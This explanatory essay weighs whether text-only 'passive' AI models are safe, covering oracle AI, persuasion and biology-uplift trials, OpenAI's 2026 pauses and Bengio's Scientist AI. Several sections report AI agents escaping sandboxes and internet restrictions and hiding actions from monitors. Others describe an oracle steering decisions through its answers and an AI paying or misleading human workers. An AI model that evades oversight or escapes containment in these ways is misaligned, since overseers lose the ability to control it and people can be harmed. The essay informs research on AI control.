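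In *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, from February 2026, Smith writes, for example, that AI "will need humans as its agents in the physical world for years to come".

The claim is that AI in general, including the machines it might control, can't do physical work without people. An AI would most clearly need that ability to cause the harm Smith is discussing, which is exterminating humanity or making it powerless. To survive afterwards, the AI would have to run a whole chain of production by itself, from mining minerals to making chips and robots. A terrorist who uses AI to design a virus doesn't need any of that, which is partly why Smith ranks bioterrorism higher.

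The phrase "for years to come" makes the claim a forecast about a limited period. Smith doesn't think the limit is permanent, and he says only that robotics is still fairly rudimentary. He also says that AI would need changes to its algorithms before it could survive alone, "long memory, for one", so this part of his claim depends on whether developers make those changes. Whether they have already begun depends on what he means by memory. Agents in 2026 can store notes for months, but their networks generally don't learn from use.

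Fully automatic mines and factories, which don't exist yet, would end the protection that comes from an AI's need for human workers. But that protection could fail sooner, because an AI that needs workers doesn't necessarily need their informed consent. It could pay them or mislead them. In ARC's tests in 2023, one agent had a debit card and an account on a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. Smith himself quotes a scenario of Yudkowsky's in which an AI bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know they are dealing with an AI. So the need for workers protects people only if enough of them would notice what the work was for and refuse to do it.

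Smith's statement is therefore a decent reason to rank a robot uprising below other worries in 2026. Smith gives no number of years, so it would be a poor reason to ignore the subject until 2035. Smith himself says the delay gives people time to think about prevention, and he wants some of them working on it now.

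## Would keeping models passive make them safe?

Suppose a language model had no tools or stored notes and wrote only in reply to a person, who could close the window at any time. It could not have broken into Hugging Face or reached the files behind Australia's Medicare statistics, because those incidents needed software that carried out the model's commands. It could cause harm only through people who read its output, by persuading them of something false, teaching them how to do harm they already intended, or giving them bad advice that they followed in good faith.

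### An oracle that only answers questions

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined an extreme form of this arrangement, an "Oracle AI" that only answers questions. Armstrong and his colleagues worried that a system far more intelligent than any person would have great power to steer the future towards its own, possibly flawed, goals. People would choose the questions and decide how to act on the answers, but the answers would influence those decisions.

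The paper discusses several ways to control an oracle. According to LessWrong's reference page *Oracle AI*, its topics include physical security (or "boxing"), the danger that the oracle will manipulate people, and which questions are safe to ask. Another is utility indifference, which means designing the system's goals so that it has no reason to cause or prevent a particular event, such as people switching it off. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom found considerable difficulties even with a system this restricted, but thought it might be safer than an unrestricted one.

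Limiting an oracle to very short answers doesn't solve the problem. Twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one plan from about a million ($2^{20}$). If people acted on every answer, an oracle with a goal of its own could in effect choose the plan. Someone who understood the subject might notice, but people would mostly consult an oracle about things they didn't understand.

An oracle's answer to a question about the future can also affect what happens. Suppose a government asks an oracle whether a bank will fail this month, and publishes the answer. If the answer is yes, depositors may take out their money and make it true. Pretraining avoids rewarding a model for this kind of influence, because the text it learns to predict already exists. But if a developer rewarded a model for forecasts that came true after people had read them, the model could earn rewards by influencing events through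 text alone.

These arguments are about an oracle that has goals and is cleverer than its readers. Today's chatbots may have no lasting goals, but researchers have tested how well they persuade people.

### Fourteen minutes of conversation

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. The AI systems only typed replies, in conversations of at most ten turns, so they behaved much like the chatbots of early 2023.

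In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100. They then chatted with an AI or a human persuader, without being told which, and rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic. The persuasive conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

The researchers gave the strongest human persuaders cash prizes and time to prepare. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the policy positions and did about eight hours of paid research. The table shows how much each group shifted people's agreement relative to the comparison group, and how much more the AI systems shifted it.

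| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved by one point, which could have been chance, and the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

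Most of the AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it gave. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to about the same speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in its conversations also fell, from about 37 to 12. A company could therefore make a chatbot less persuasive by limiting how much it writes, whether or not it has tools.

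Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. When more of the claims were false, participants were hardly any more likely to feel lied to. People who read a text-only system's output may therefore miss much of what is wrong with it.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 21 pence more than the comparison group, and those who had talked to professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more.

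But the effects had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, and few people would otherwise spend 14 minutes reading political arguments from an unknown chatbot.

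The results show that a political campaign or a swindler could use a model that only writes text as a highly skilled persuader. They don't show that a model would try to manipulate anyone unprompted, because the researchers had told the AI systems to be persuasive. They are also weak evidence about whether an oracle could persuade its gatekeepers to let it out, since the gatekeepers would know they were dealing with an AI and would expect tricks.

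### Novices in a laboratory

Noah Smith argued in 2023 that a chatbot could give a terrorist only information that was already in books or on the web. To test that claim, researchers need to measure what a model adds to an internet search.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus is a type used in gene therapy. All of the participants could use the internet, and a random half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off. Nobody taught the participants the methods or told them which materials they needed.

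The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant.

The models may still have helped a little. In the group that had them, 68.8 per cent of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent in the other group. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner and got further on most of the intermediate steps. In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that access to models made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean the models made success less likely, to 2.62.

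So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a substantial benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Newer models might also help more than those of mid-2025, and people might get better at using them.

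*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a much larger benefit for biology tasks done on a computer. Novices with language models answered about 17 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with about 5 per cent for those with only the internet. On one test of longer written answers about virology, though, the models made no clear difference.

The studies used different tasks and people, so the gap between them could have several causes. One likely cause is that laboratory work takes manual skill and the ability to recognize healthy cells. Participants in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can demonstrate a technique. The models also often gave them the wrong DNA sequences and materials. If a model can only talk, a would-be terrorist still has to do the physical work, which was a considerable obstacle in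 2025. The obstacle would be smaller for an expert, or for someone who could connect a model to automated laboratory equipment.

### Following advice in good faith

A person can also do harm simply by trusting a model. For example, someone with a full hard disk might ask a chatbot how to free some space, then run the command it suggests and delete a folder holding the only copy of their family photographs. The photographs would be lost just as they would if an agent had run the command itself.

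In 2016, Amodei and colleagues expected systems that only make recommendations to do relatively little harm. That is reasonable when the user can judge the recommendation. The person with the full disk could have looked in the folder first. But someone who asks for help with an unfamiliar programming language may have no practical way to check the answer, so their approval is mostly a formality.

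Rare errors can also add up across many users. If a million people ask for the same kind of advice, and one answer in a thousand is dangerous, and one person in ten acts without checking, then about a hundred people will follow dangerous advice. OpenAI has admitted that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations. This is a more serious version of the same problem, because a person in crisis may be less able to question what the chatbot tells them.

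A chatbot that only talks can still be harmful, but it generally leaves people time to stop the harm, because a reader can put off a decision or ask someone else.

### Eleven days without tools

In 2026 OpenAI twice temporarily removed some or all tools from its most capable models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the first occasion, after the attack on Hugging Face in July. The company stopped running its leading models in research wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then decided case by case which other work could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release for two weeks, and in August it was still holding back its largest planned training run.

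The second pause was broader. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that an agent in a training run had got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)". Inference means running a model after training. Taken literally, this still let people run those models as plain chatbots, so it came close to making them passive again. OpenAI later spoke of resuming "internal" inference, which suggests that its customers had kept their agents throughout.

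Some news reports give a different reason for the pause. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* connects it with separate incidents on US government websites. Teknisk Ukeblad's Norwegian report *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* says the decision came a few hours after OpenAI disclosed that it was investigating those incidents.

According to Teknisk Ukeblad, OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. This left OpenAI to judge for itself whether it had met the condition. The company also said it expected to need more pauses as the technology developed.

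The pause ended on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, which puts its start on 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the escape to 2 September, which may be a misprint. OpenAI didn't announce the end of the pause until 23 October.

Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. They found previously unknown flaws in software that OpenAI used and mistakes in how it had set up its own services. Some of these let the agents escape their sandboxes and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and said it had not found a way out that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding what they were doing from its monitors.

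The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a trial review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed every weakness affecting its working safeguards, but they had not verified this.

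OpenAI barred its models from the internet during training and then resumed the training. This didn't make them permanently passive, because a model can still learn to use tools in an environment without internet access, and a developer can connect it to the internet later. On 17 November, OpenAI released two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, for professional use and for other companies to build into their products (Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026)).

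The episode does show that a company can quickly take tools away from a model if it controls the software around the model. It can't do this with a model that other people have downloaded, or with a competitor's model.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to build an AI system that is passive by design. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a 2025 paper he wrote with colleagues, describes this "Scientist AI", which is meant to explain the world without pursuing goals in it. Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero that year to develop the idea.

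The system would have two parts. One proposes theories that might explain the available data and estimates how probable each of them is. The other answers questions by combining what the theories predict:

$$P(y \mid x, D) = \sum_{T} P(T \mid D)\, P(y \mid x, T)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ a possible answer, $D$ the data and $T$ a theory. Suppose two theories about a drug are equally probable, and one gives it a 90 per cent chance of working while the other gives it 10 per cent. The system averages the two and answers 50 per cent, instead of choosing one theory and giving a confident answer.

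Scientist AI would also treat a person's writing as evidence about them and try to explain why they wrote it, whereas a language model learns to continue a swindler's letter as the swindler would. This difference is a response to the worry Filan raised with Leike, that a model might pick up goals from the people it learns to predict.

The trouble is that anyone with access to a good predictor can use it to choose actions. A short program could list the possible actions, ask the system how likely each is to achieve a goal $g$, and carry out the best one:

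$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a} P(g \mid a, D)$$

The program would then add the result to the data and query Scientist AI again. Scientist AI would be unchanged and would still only answer questions, but together with the program it would be an agent. Better predictions would make the agent more capable. This happened to language models in 2023, when Auto-GPT ran GPT-4 in a loop.

Bengio and his colleagues expect that others may build agents anyway, so they suggest using Scientist AI as a guardrail. An agent would propose an action, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that it causes harm, and other software would block the action if the estimate was too high. People would have to define harm well enough for the system to predict it, and the system would have to predict anything the agent could cause. Even if it caught most harmful actions, the small risks it let through would add up over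 time.

The guardrail also helps only if the agent's developer installs it. Somebody could turn the predictor into an agent by wrapping it in a loop without the guardrail. The owner of a Scientist AI could make this harder by blocking outside programs from using it, but would lose many useful applications.

Even so, the design could reduce risk. If a predictor has no goals of its own, people need to worry only about what they ask it and what they connect it to. If a model has learned to work around restrictions, as OpenAI's long-running model did, they also have to worry about what the model itself might do.

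### What a passive model costs

In *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini*, OpenAI (2025) said that combining reasoning with full access to tools made the two models significantly stronger on academic tests and real-world tasks. The smaller model, o4-mini, scored 99.5 per cent on a competition mathematics exam when it could run programs. OpenAI warned against comparing that score with those of models without tools, because a computer makes the exam easier. Customers want tools for the same reason, since they make calculations easier.

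Eloundou and colleagues estimated in 2023 that building software around a language model could more than triple the share of work tasks the model speeds up. A company that avoided only agents would lose just part of that gain.

Companies that keep using agents have to pay to supervise them. In August, OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. It also estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it monitored. That is a considerable expense, but giving up agents would cost far more.

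Competition makes even a short delay difficult. Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and used some of the time to fix security weaknesses (UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*). UNN notes that Anthropic waits 14 days before using new models in AI research, while Amodei had recommended 60 to 90. It attributes the difference to pressure from investors who want new models quickly. Anthropic had gone public earlier in November, and its shares had at one point fallen below their initial price.

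Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told the news site Axios that the companies are discussing whether to keep some future models in-house. Anthropic replied that this would not remove the risks, according to Exame. OpenAI's experience supports that, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test.

Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that all developers agree to limit how capable their models become until they can monitor them better. A common limit would put a company at less of a disadvantage for waiting, because its competitors would be waiting too. The limit would apply to chatbots as well as agents, so it might reduce some of the harm that text alone can cause.

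Pachocki suggests measuring, among other things, how well a model predicts the next token. But these scores are hard to compare between laboratories because they use different data, and training after pretraining can make a model more capable without changing its score. Pachocki therefore wants developers to combine several measures. A limit based only on text prediction could miss much of what a model learns when its developer trains it to use tools.
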